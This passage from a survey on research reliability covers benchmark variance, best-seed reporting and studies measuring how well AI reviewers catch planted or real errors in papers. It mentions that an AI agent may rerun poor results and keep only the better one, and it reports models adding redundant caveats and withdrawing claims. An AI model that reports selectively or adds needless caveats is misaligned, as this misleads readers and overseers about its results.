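The problem extends beyond reinforcement learning. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks involving images, text and proteins, varying one source of randomness at a time. The choice of training and test data caused the most variance, and the random initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Reruns that change only the initial weights therefore understate the uncertainty. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements.

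Bouthillier and colleagues simulated several ways of deciding whether a new method is better. Comparing single runs and requiring a gain as large as the typical published one gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Their own rule uses how often the new method wins when both methods run on the same random split of the data. To count as better, the new method needs a confidence interval for this win rate that lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. This rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

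*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make results look better than they are. One is reporting only the best random seed. Picking the best of 10,000 seeds was alone enough to produce a 1.82% gain on ImageNet, a large image test. Another is choosing the evaluation program that gives the most favorable score. The language model Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on the MMLU question set with one program than with two others. The list also includes leaving negative results unpublished and drawing general conclusions from a narrow benchmark. Leech and colleagues don't estimate how common these practices are.

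They classify picking a lucky seed as deliberate, but it can also happen in good faith. A researcher or an AI agent may suspect a bug when a score is poor, rerun the program and keep the better result, but never rerun it when the score is good.

### What a reader can see

| Problem | Can a careful reader of the paper find it? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No error bars or number of runs | Yes | The paper |
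| A claim about "any business" after a test at one company | Yes | The paper |
| A sentence that contradicts a table | Yes | The paper |
| Missing benchmarks | Sometimes, if the reader knows the usual set | A list of every benchmark the team tried |
| The best of five runs, presented as the only run | No | The full record of runs |
| Tests that the team ran and left out | No | The full record of analyses |

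*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends that every paper state the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware and how the researchers tuned each method, including the baselines. These details help a reader judge the result, but they don't show whether the team discarded other runs. If there is no record of every run, someone can rerun both methods on new seeds. In the example with two identical programs, the expected gain would fall from 1.16 points to zero.

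Selection is easier to judge when the researchers disclose it. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports both the average and the best result from three seeds per method, without error bars. Taking the best run of every method is fairer than doing so for only one, but it still favours the method whose scores vary more. If one method's scores have a standard deviation of two points and the other's have one, comparing the best of three runs favours the first method by about 0.85 points.

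### Checking numbers and *p*-values

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and had two older open models review them. Some errors invalidated a statistical claim, for example by adding "*p* = 0.08" to a sentence that called a result significant. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of these statistical errors and Qwen2.5-VL caught 28%. Neither caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. One likely reason is that the *p*-value contradicts the word "significant" in the same sentence, while a reversed trend contradicts a table or passage elsewhere.

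Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised the models' overall recall across error types from 12.1% to 22.2%. Alharbi doesn't report a false alarm rate, so the instruction may also have increased false alarms. Newer models would probably do better, but reporting a best-of-five score creates no contradiction in the text for any model to find.

Ordinary software can compare numbers more reliably, once each claim is linked to its data. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a testing library that caught all 553 errors planted in results tables. It also found sentences in two published papers that contradict the papers' own tables, and the papers' authors confirmed the contradictions. The library raised no false alarms on 19 sound controls, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Another 189 claims lacked a complete link to the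 data, and most of them need a different kind of check.

Evidence from other sciences is even more limited. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that a human had noticed four statistical or presentation errors in biomedical papers. GPT-5 found one of them, plus three that the human had missed. Two other models reported errors that did not exist.

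### Judging whether a claim is too strong

In early 2025, models were poor at explaining why a particular claim was doubtful. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden et al., 2025) gave four models claims that reviewers at the NeurIPS conference had disputed, and asked for a weakness in each. More than 80% of the answers differed from the reviewers' objections. Some of these answers may have been valid, but many were generic.

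Newer systems do much better when they can gather evidence. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested several on claims from 300 papers. Human annotators had labelled the claims as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. Claude Code, Codex and the paper's own system, also called FactReview, could search the literature and run code where it was available.

| System | Flawed or questioned claims it found | Flawed or questioned claims it called supported | Supported claims it called supported |
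|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one call | 43.7% | 29.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 16.8% | 80.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 70.6% | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview with GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 6.8% | 77.6% |

FactReview wrongly flags at most 22.4% of supported claims, and probably fewer, because that figure includes claims it only labeled unverified. In one paper, it found that the researchers had credited most of their image quality to the wrong component. Removing that component worsened the quality score by 4.49, while removing another worsened it by 15.38.

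Part of FactReview's advantage comes from using a program with fixed rules to turn the evidence into a verdict. With the program, FactReview labeled 6.8% of flawed or questioned claims as supported. That rose to 12.4% when the language model applied the same rules to the same evidence. Similarly, in *Tampered ML*, models often identified a flaw but gave it too little weight. The totals combine claims about experiments with claims about novelty and proofs, so they don't show how well these systems judge statistics.

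In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied overstatement in 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ML papers. They had eight language models score each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the reviewers' comments. A small model trained on these scores reached an agreement of 0.58 with them, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for the best models without this training. In one example, it gave 0.85 to a claim to "formally prove" something that the paper had only observed, and 0.1 to a version beginning "Our observations suggest". A model that scored claims only on how cautiously they were worded would also put these two in the right order.

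The larger problem is that the reference scores themselves come from language models. Two human experts checked 30 examples and agreed with the scores fairly well. Other evidence is less reassuring:

- Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had a language model compare claims with a summary of each paper's results. Human checkers agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels they examined and with none of the 12 "overstated" ones.
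- In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges looked for overclaiming in 1,602 runs by scientific agents. At least one judge reported it in 54.4% of the runs, but all three did so in only 12.9%.

Models may be more selective when they have to correct a claim than when they label it. Liao and colleagues also asked models to rewrite paragraphs from papers published before ChatGPT to address a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-6 Astra often withdrew the researchers' claims, although it saw only one paragraph at a time. Two PhD students compared its changes with the full papers, and both classed 18 of the changes as retractions. The students agreed that eight of the retracted claims were overstated or contradicted, and did not agree that any were supported.

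The models were less selective when they added caveats. Of 60 caveats by GPT-6 Astra and two other models, both students judged 36 redundant and 16 warranted. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models added almost no caveats. The study doesn't measure recall, because the students mostly examined claims that GPT-6 Astra had withdrawn and didn't count the overstated claims it had left unchanged.

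A model may recognise an exaggerated claim without discounting it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested models on medical abstracts with "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The models were good at detecting spin, but most were more swayed by it than human experts were when judging a study's importance.

### A test with known statistics

None of these studies measures both recall and false alarms for statistical errors in ML papers. *Fisher-R1* (2026) is on a related subject, but it tests whether an agent chooses a valid statistical procedure for its own analysis, not whether it notices an invalid one in someone else's.

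A better test could start with pairs of methods, applied to small models that need little compute to train. In half the pairs, the two methods would be identical except for their names. The testers would train each method 100 times. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be 0.14 points. The testers would then write short papers from these runs. The sound papers would average five runs chosen in advance, and the flawed ones would report the best of five, omit unfavourable benchmarks or claim more than the experiment tested. Some unsupported claims should be worded cautiously and some supported ones confidently, so that a checker can't rely on tone.

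Each checker would first see the paper alone and then the paper with a log of every run. Some sound papers should have the same text and numbers as a flawed paper, so that only the log shows which team discarded runs. When a checker sees only the text of either paper, the right answer would be that the text doesn't show whether the paper is sound. With 200 sound papers, the testers could measure a false alarm rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

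## How many planted errors do AI reviewers find?

The reported share of planted errors that AI systems find when reviewing whole papers ranges from below 2% to 99%. Some models are better reviewers than others, but much of the range comes from how researchers plant the errors, how many objections a reviewer may raise, and who decides whether an objection matches the planted error.

### Planting an error in a whole paper

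Changing one sentence of a paper often leaves other sentences that give the change away. Suppose the email team writes a sound paper in which each program gets fifty settings. To plant an undertuned baseline, a tester edits the method section so that the baseline runs on its default settings. If an appendix still lists fifty settings for the baseline, a reviewer can spot the mismatch without understanding why unequal tuning matters. The tester therefore also has to edit the appendix and any other sentence about equal tuning. The claim that the new component helps stays in the paper, but it no longer has good support.

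In *FLAWS*, language models do this editing. The team behind it took 623 papers from the 2025 meeting of ICML, a leading ML conference. All of them had first appeared online after January 2025, which made it less likely that the tested models had already read them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each worked through the papers in six steps:

1. List the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, rewrite one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. The error has to be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.
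3. Discard edits that announce the error or repeat a limitation the paper already admits.
4. Discard errors that a fresh copy of the same model considers too easy.
5. Mark every passage that the error affects, including passages the model didn't edit. For example, a new description of an algorithm's goal can make a later statement about its running time wrong.
6. Tell another fresh copy that the paper contains an error, and discard the error if the copy finds it.

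GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 468 (5%) passed every filter and left a paper that still compiled. Gemini wrote 4,025, of which 1,287 (32%) did. The team kept one error per paper from each model, which gave 713 altered papers. Human checkers judged 110 of 118 sampled errors to be valid.

The last filter has a large effect on the scores. At that step, GPT 5 found 53% of its remaining errors and Gemini found 47%, and the team removed all of these. Low scores on the remaining errors are therefore partly a result of the filter.

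### The number of guesses

The tested model reads the altered paper and returns up to ten short passages, with the most serious suspected error first. It succeeds if any of them matches a passage that the planted error affects.

| Model | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses | 10 guesses | Average number of passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
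| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT 5 and Grok 4 are practically tied when allowed one guess, but GPT 5 is 16 points ahead when allowed ten, largely because it uses most of its guesses while Grok 4 usually stops after about five.

GPT 5's first guess finds 9.0% of the errors. Its second and third guesses add about 5 percentage points each, its fourth through sixth add 3.6 points each, and its last four add 2.3 points each. This suggests GPT 5 has some ability to put the likeliest errors first, but its later guesses still find errors, so allowing twenty guesses instead of ten would probably raise its recall.

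Over the whole set, GPT 5 returned about 6,070 passages and found 279 planted errors, so someone checking its output would have to read about 22 passages for each planted error. Some of the other passages may point to errors already in the original papers, but those don't count toward the score. All five models date from 2025, so current models would probably find more.

### Deciding whether a review found the error

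Passages are fairly easy to score. The *FLAWS* team counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other, and computes

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (number of words in the longer passage).

Two passages count as a match if their similarity is above 0.5 or if a language model outputs "yes" after comparing them. This procedure gave the same answer as two human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

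Ordinary reviews are harder to score because reviewers describe problems in their own words. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the review, the original paragraph and the altered one, and asked whether the review identified the change. They chose the judge after testing several models on reviews of unaltered papers, where the right answer is always no. OpenAI's o3 was right 99.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.1%. On outlines, which mention more of a paper's content, their scores fell to 97.4% and 72.4%.

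One planted error removed a scaling factor from an equation. GPT-4.1 counted an outline of the unaltered paper as catching this error because the outline criticised the factor as arbitrary. o3's response noted that this criticism assumed the factor was present. But o3 also missed some correct detections, recognising them only 86.8% of the time in 50 reviews that had caught the planted error.

The choice of judge can change the results considerably. If a reviewer's true recall is *r*, and a judge recognises a share *s* of the real finds and wrongly credits a share *e* of the misses, then

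measured recall = *sr* + *e*(1 − *r*).

Suppose *s* is 86.8% for both judges. A reviewer that finds 10% of the errors would score 8.8% with o3 as the judge and 14.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reviewer that finds 70% would score 61% with o3 and 63% with Gemini. A lenient judge raises weak reviewers' scores more than strong reviewers' scores, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) avoided this kind of judgement in *Automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning in research papers*, whose title states their conclusion. According to *FLAWS*, they planted errors in the logic of papers and used a small text classifier to measure how much this shifted the AI reviews towards questions of soundness. A reviewer that complains about soundness in every paper gets no credit for doing so. But the method doesn't show whether a reviewer located the error, because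 the classifier may register no change when a review replaces a vague complaint about soundness with an exact description of the planted flaw.

### Contradictions close to the main claim and far from it

Teo and colleagues changed one paragraph in each paper and left the rest alone, so that the error was the contradiction between them. In one paper, they changed the stated computational complexity of an improved algorithm from the same as the original algorithm's to higher, which undermined the case for using the improved version.

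Each planted error is graded for severity by its distance from a paper's main claims. A language model first mapped each paper as a network in which evidence, methods and lesser claims link to the claims they support. A main claim has distance 0, its direct support has distance 1, and so on. Another model then wrote one contradiction for each distance, which produced 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences.

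The team's review system outlines the paper, takes detailed critical notes, and then writes the review. Counting a contradiction as caught if any of four reviews found it, the system caught more than 70% of those at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this lead came from the underlying model, since the team's system used Claude Sonnet 4 and the others used OpenAI models. One of the other systems improved considerably when Teo and colleagues gave it the same Claude model, but it still caught fewer contradictions than the team's system.

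All the systems generally caught fewer contradictions as the distance from the main claim grew. An error far from the main claim can still do serious damage, because distance only describes a sentence's place in the argument. In the email paper, for example, the sentence about how the team split the data would be a minor implementation detail, but a leak in that split could invalidate the main result.

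### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims. The first set was so easy that it couldn't separate the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The table shows seven of the eleven systems in the results.

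| System | Errors found, of 100 | Comments raised | Comments per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial review tool | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial review tool | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

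Systems that raised more comments generally found more errors. Litvak didn't check whether comments that didn't match a planted error were right, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning raised about 51 comments per paper. Some may describe flaws that were already in the original papers, and others may be baseless. The recall figures are also somewhat uncertain because a language model matched the comments to the planted errors and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

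Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best single system. Pooling helps because different models miss different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, though Litvak didn't vary the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

The systems still often miss the same errors. If their misses were independent, all eleven would miss a given error only about once in 6,500 cases, and each of the 100 errors would probably have been found by at least one system. Instead, all eleven missed seven of them, so some errors are hard for every system.

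Pooling reviewers' comments also creates more to read. The eleven systems raised 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. False alarms accumulate too. If five reviewers each independently raised a baseless objection to 10% of sound papers, 41% of sound papers would receive at least one.

### Why omissions are hard

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted the details of a paper's preregistration, a public record of the planned analysis that researchers file in advance. Litvak also deleted the statement that the paper reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported the best, so a careful reviewer would ask about this.

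To notice a deleted sentence, a reviewer has to know what should be there, as with missing baselines and ablations, because there is no altered text to compare with the rest of the paper. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test of an easier task, in which models had both the original document and the shortened one and were still bad at identifying what was missing.

Objecting to every gap isn't a good solution either, because many sound papers leave something out. If a paper doesn't mention excluded participants, a reviewer has reason to ask about them, but there may have been none. A fixed list of such questions, like the model info sheet for leakage, would probably help more than a general request for a review.

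### Recall and harshness

A reviewer that is harsh to every paper can also appear to catch flawed ones. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles published that year in 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun then planted a methodological or statistical flaw in the same articles, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

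If a harsh verdict counted as finding the flaw, the harshest model would have 100% recall, as would any reviewer that flagged everything. Naming the specific flaw is better evidence, but an editor also needs to know how often the reviewer raises equally serious objections to sound papers.

Suppose an editor has 100 papers, 20 of them seriously flawed, and can choose between two reviewers. The first demands major revision of every paper and names the real flaw in 60% of the flawed ones, so 12 of the 100 demands are for a real flaw. The second names the real flaw in 40% of the flawed papers, accepts the other flawed papers, and demands major revision of 10% of the sound ones, so 8 of the 16 demands are for a real flaw. If the editor has time to investigate only 16 papers, the second reviewer is far more useful, despite naming fewer flaws.

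Some of the harsh verdicts on the 200 articles may be fair, because publication in a good journal doesn't prove that a paper is sound. But the models reviewed the same articles, so the range from 17.5% to 100% mostly reflects how strict each model is. Hamroun calls the result an uneven signal that depends on the model and the framing.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both the share of planted errors that AI reviewers caught and their false objections, using 15 recent ML papers and 15 from astrophysics. Each reviewer saw one unaltered copy of each paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy usually contained four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one general error. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a typo or a small change in a decimal, to blatant, such as an abstract that contradicts the paper.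 Three judges from different companies decided whether each review had caught the errors.

With a 978-line set of reviewing instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the 180 errors in the ML papers. Most systems had false positive rates below 10% on the unaltered copies. A reviewer can therefore have high recall without raising many baseless objections, at least for errors of this kind. Many of these errors are slips that a careful reader can confirm by doing a calculation or rereading the text, and Zubeldia and colleagues didn't remove the ones that were easy for models.

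The share of errors found depended heavily on both the model and the instructions. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the errors when the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and 37.3% with the long instructions. GPT-5.5 barely improved, from 60.5% to 61.3%.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested the detector from PaperAudit-Bench, another benchmark that plants errors in ML papers. The detector, which uses the small open model Qwen3-14B, found only 1.7% of the errors in this study's ML papers. A second small model, trained on conference reviews, found 2.8%. A detector released with one set of planted errors can thus miss almost all the errors in another set. The small model may be the main reason for the detector's low score, so the result is weak evidence of how hard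 the errors in PaperAudit-Bench are.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The highest scores come from tests with a fixed list of errors. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article for a Russian science site, that 15 models found 53% to 99% of the methodological errors in clinical trial papers, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, and GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. Some of the papers came from an older study of human reviewers, and the others were trial papers published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error.

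These models are much newer than those in the other tests, and their scores suggest that the best of them now handle standard errors in clinical trials very well. However, the judges, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, come from the same company as the top-scoring model. Also, a natural error in an ML paper may not fit any of 14 known types.

The mix of errors affects recall as much as their difficulty does. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If a reviewer finds 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of confounds, its recall is 55% on a test with equal numbers of each. If four out of five natural errors are confounds, its recall in real use is 34%. Litvak considered estimating the true mix by having AI reviewers search real papers and then correcting for the share of each type that they miss. If they find 10% of one type,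 each error they find would count as ten. But the correction fails for any type that they never find, such as the seven omissions.

Planted errors can also read differently from natural ones. When Teo and colleagues had people rate 50 of their contradictions, 34% didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences, and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. How many errors reviewers find also depends on which model wrote them. In *FLAWS*, all five models found fewer of GPT 5's errors than of Gemini's. DeepSeek, which wrote none of them, found 28% of GPT 5's and 39% of Gemini's. GPT 5 may write subtler errors, or it may have filtered out more of the easy ones.

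A more basic difference is that a planted error changes only the text, while many natural errors change the experiment. If quoted replies leak into the email team's test set, the leak raises the scores, and the team writes its tables, abstract and conclusion from those scores. The paper is then consistent, and its only false sentence may be the conclusion. When a tester plants the same leak by editing the description of the split, the numbers still come from a sound experiment, and a sentence the tester overlooked may contradict the new description. Planted errors of this kind are probably easier to find than natural ones. The review system that caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims found only 16% to 26% of the known errors in withdrawn papers, though most of those papers were in mathematics and physics.

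## Can AI find real errors in published papers?

Unlike planted errors, the natural errors in published papers have no complete list to check an AI reviewer's findings against. Suppose a team has published a correction to one number in a table, and the AI instead flags a wrong sign in an equation. Someone has to work through the equation to find out whether the AI has found a new error or raised a false alarm. Recall, the share of all errors that the AI finds, is even harder to measure because it depends partly on errors that nobody has found yet.

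### Errors that researchers have admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, avoided disputes by using only errors that a paper's own authors had acknowledged. Their benchmark, SPOT, draws on papers that researchers withdrew from arXiv, an online archive, and on comments from PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published work. They kept only recent papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen, and only errors that a reader could identify from the paper itself. That left 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. Of these, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated images and 18 were mismatched numbers. Only two concerned the setup of an experiment.

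Ten models read the papers and listed every error they could find. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. In a typical run, it found about 19 of the 91 errors and listed roughly 300 other items that were not among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with a recall of 10.1% and a precision of 3.1%.

SPOT counts all the other flags as false alarms, although some could be real errors that are missing from the list. If a share *u* of them is real, then

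true precision = *p* + *u*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the measured precision. With *u* at 10%, o3's precision would be about 15% instead of 6%.

To see how often this happens, Son and colleagues had experts check the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on two withdrawn papers. Only one unlisted flag was right, about a surface area given in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. In the same paper, o3 flagged a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other after. In the other paper, on mathematics, both models criticised only the one section that the real gap did not affect. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that o3's low precision came mostly from wrong flags rather than an incomplete list.

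### Newer models on the same errors

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Google researchers Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass through each paper. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which calls the same model many times, found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into sections, uses more computing time on the harder ones and has agents check each section. A final agent combines their findings and uses Google Search to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

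Progress since 2025 is probably smaller than the rise from 21.1% to 55.2% suggests. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, where o3 found no errors. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in at least one of four attempts. Google's grader was also more lenient because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, though a researcher audited every grade. The newer model's training data may have included the withdrawal notices, and PAT can search the web.

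PAT found 26 of the 29 errors, but the sample is so small that its true recall on errors like these could be from about 74% to 96%. Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision, so it is unclear how many false alarms PAT also raised.

### Counting errors in 2,500 AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, had no list of the real errors in the papers they studied, so they checked a sample of the errors the AI reported themselves. They randomly chose 2,500 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and in the journal TMLR. GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective errors, such as a wrong formula or a number that differs between the text and a table. A second GPT-5 call removed false alarms and marked as "substantive" the errors that might change a result or mislead a typical reader. The instructions for both calls excluded matters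 of judgement, including the design of experiments.

The checker flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Of the flagged errors, 54.0% were in the mathematics. The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive error was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% in TMLR.

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive flag and examined all 316 flags on them. They confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real errors and considered 86 of those substantive. The checker had marked 76 as substantive, including 62 of the same 86. One example is a mistake in probability theory that invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or faulty conversion of the PDF into text, which in one case dropped a square root sign.

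SPOT's scoring rule would make this checker look very poor. Most SPOT papers have one listed error. If the same were true of these 60 papers, at most 60 of the 316 flags could count as correct, so precision could be no higher than 19%.

The 83.2% figure also has weaknesses. The people who confirmed the flags had built the checker, and papers with a suspected substantive error may not be typical.

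For recall, the team went back to planted errors. They put 90 into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0%. If it finds natural errors at the same rate, the average paper contains

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

objective errors. If it finds only 30% of natural errors, the average is about 13.

The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed errors, and 157 of those fixes were correct. The study reports a success rate of 75.8%, which counts only the errors for which the checker proposed a fix. Across all 240 errors, the rate was 65%.

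### Are AI papers getting worse?

| Venue | Flags per paper in the first period | Flags per paper in 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–2023) | 5.5 | 10% |

Chance doesn't explain the rise at NeurIPS. The overall average has a standard error of 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 flags per paper. With 100 NeurIPS papers per year, the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of about 0.28. The observed difference is 2.1, about 7.5 times that. The rise at TMLR is only about twice its standard error.

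Longer files could explain part of the increase. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file only in 2024–2025, so the checker had more text to read in recent papers. To test this, Bianchi and colleagues repeated the count on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive flag still rose, so file length doesn't explain the whole increase, although ten pages may hold more equations and tables than they used to.

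The checker itself could also be responsible for the increase in flags. At 83.2% precision, it would have found about 3.2 real errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021. If it found the same number in 2025, the other 2.7 flags per paper would be false alarms, and precision would have fallen to 54%. One possible cause of such a large drop is that GPT-5 had no search tool, so it may have flagged datasets or models as nonexistent because they appeared after its training. Outdated knowledge was among the problems that authors most often reported with PAT. Alternatively, the checker's recall could be about 55% higher on newer papers, for instance because they spell out more of their mathematics.

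Separate accuracy figures for each year would help decide between these explanations. Testers could check the same number of flagged errors from 2021 and 2025, and plant the same kinds of errors in papers from both years. Until then, the study is good evidence that published AI papers contain many small errors, but weaker evidence that the number is growing.

### Counterexamples to theorems

A reported error in a theorem is easier to confirm when it comes with a counterexample, a specific case in which the theorem fails. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from mathematics papers on arXiv and searched for counterexamples. The counterexamples were then checked, and each error was rated by how serious it was.

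| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| The theorem fails as worded, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row amounts to 39 papers in the first period and two in the second. If the rate had stayed at 5.9%, the second period would have two or fewer only about 1% of the time. The share of papers with any counterexample fell from 64% to 39%, a drop far too large to be chance.

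Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that models may have a harder time finding errors in arguments that an AI helped write. In either case, the count of detected errors could fall faster than the true number. When authors check their drafts with a model similar to GPT-6.1 Sol, the remaining errors are mostly ones such models miss, so a later count with GPT-6.1 Sol will miss them too.

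In a smaller check, *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) used AI to examine a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real, including a faulty proof in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. This is encouraging, but five is a small sample. A checker whose flags were correct only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in 20.

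### Google's checker in use

Google has offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, and of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Buntz (2026) reports in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors* that these pilots covered more than 15,000 manuscripts. Google released a public version called Deep Review on October 14, 2026. A review takes about 10 to 20 minutes, and each comment links to the passage it concerns.

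The ICML pilot is the most relevant to machine learning. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the tool, PAT, reviewed about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said PAT had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of respondents with experimental results said they had run new experiments because of the feedback.

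These figures show that many authors found the tool useful, but they don't measure its accuracy. There was only about one response for every five papers, and authors who got a helpful review may have been more likely to answer. A new experiment also doesn't imply that the old one was wrong. Most or all of the feedback was factually grounded according to 64.8% of ICML respondents and 55.8% of STOC respondents. PAT sometimes calls a correct proof wrong, a problem Google is still working on. For the ICML survey, the retrospective reports that 73.3% of respondents found the feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful, while the later paper reports 90.7%.

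Outside assessments are mostly individual cases or impressions. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes a bug that a Google model found in a cryptography paper after human readers had missed it. *A review of Google’s AI paper checker* (Byrnes, 2026) calls Deep Review "impressive, flawed, and historic".

### What carries over to machine learning

The results on wrong formulas and inconsistent numbers apply directly to machine learning, since Bianchi and colleagues examined only AI papers. They provide much less evidence about flawed experiments, because SPOT excludes errors that a reader can detect only with the code or outside data, and the GPT-5 checker had instructions to ignore experimental design.

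Even when a checker correctly flags an error, the paper alone may not show what the researchers did. In a robotics paper that Bianchi and colleagues describe, the text gives 500 training steps and a table gives 1,000. The checker correctly flagged that one of the numbers is wrong, but only the code or the logs can show how many steps the researchers ran and whether every method in the comparison got the same number.

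A single counterexample also can't refute an experimental claim. The new email classifier can miss one complaint and still be more accurate on average. Some faults, such as the misspelt column name that blanked every subject line, aren't visible in the paper. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a system that reruns selected experiments to find such faults.

PAT can criticise an experiment from the text, for example by pointing out a possible confound or a missing comparison. The authors then have to use their own code and data to check whether the criticism is right, as the ICML authors who ran new experiments did.

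### The cost of checking a flag

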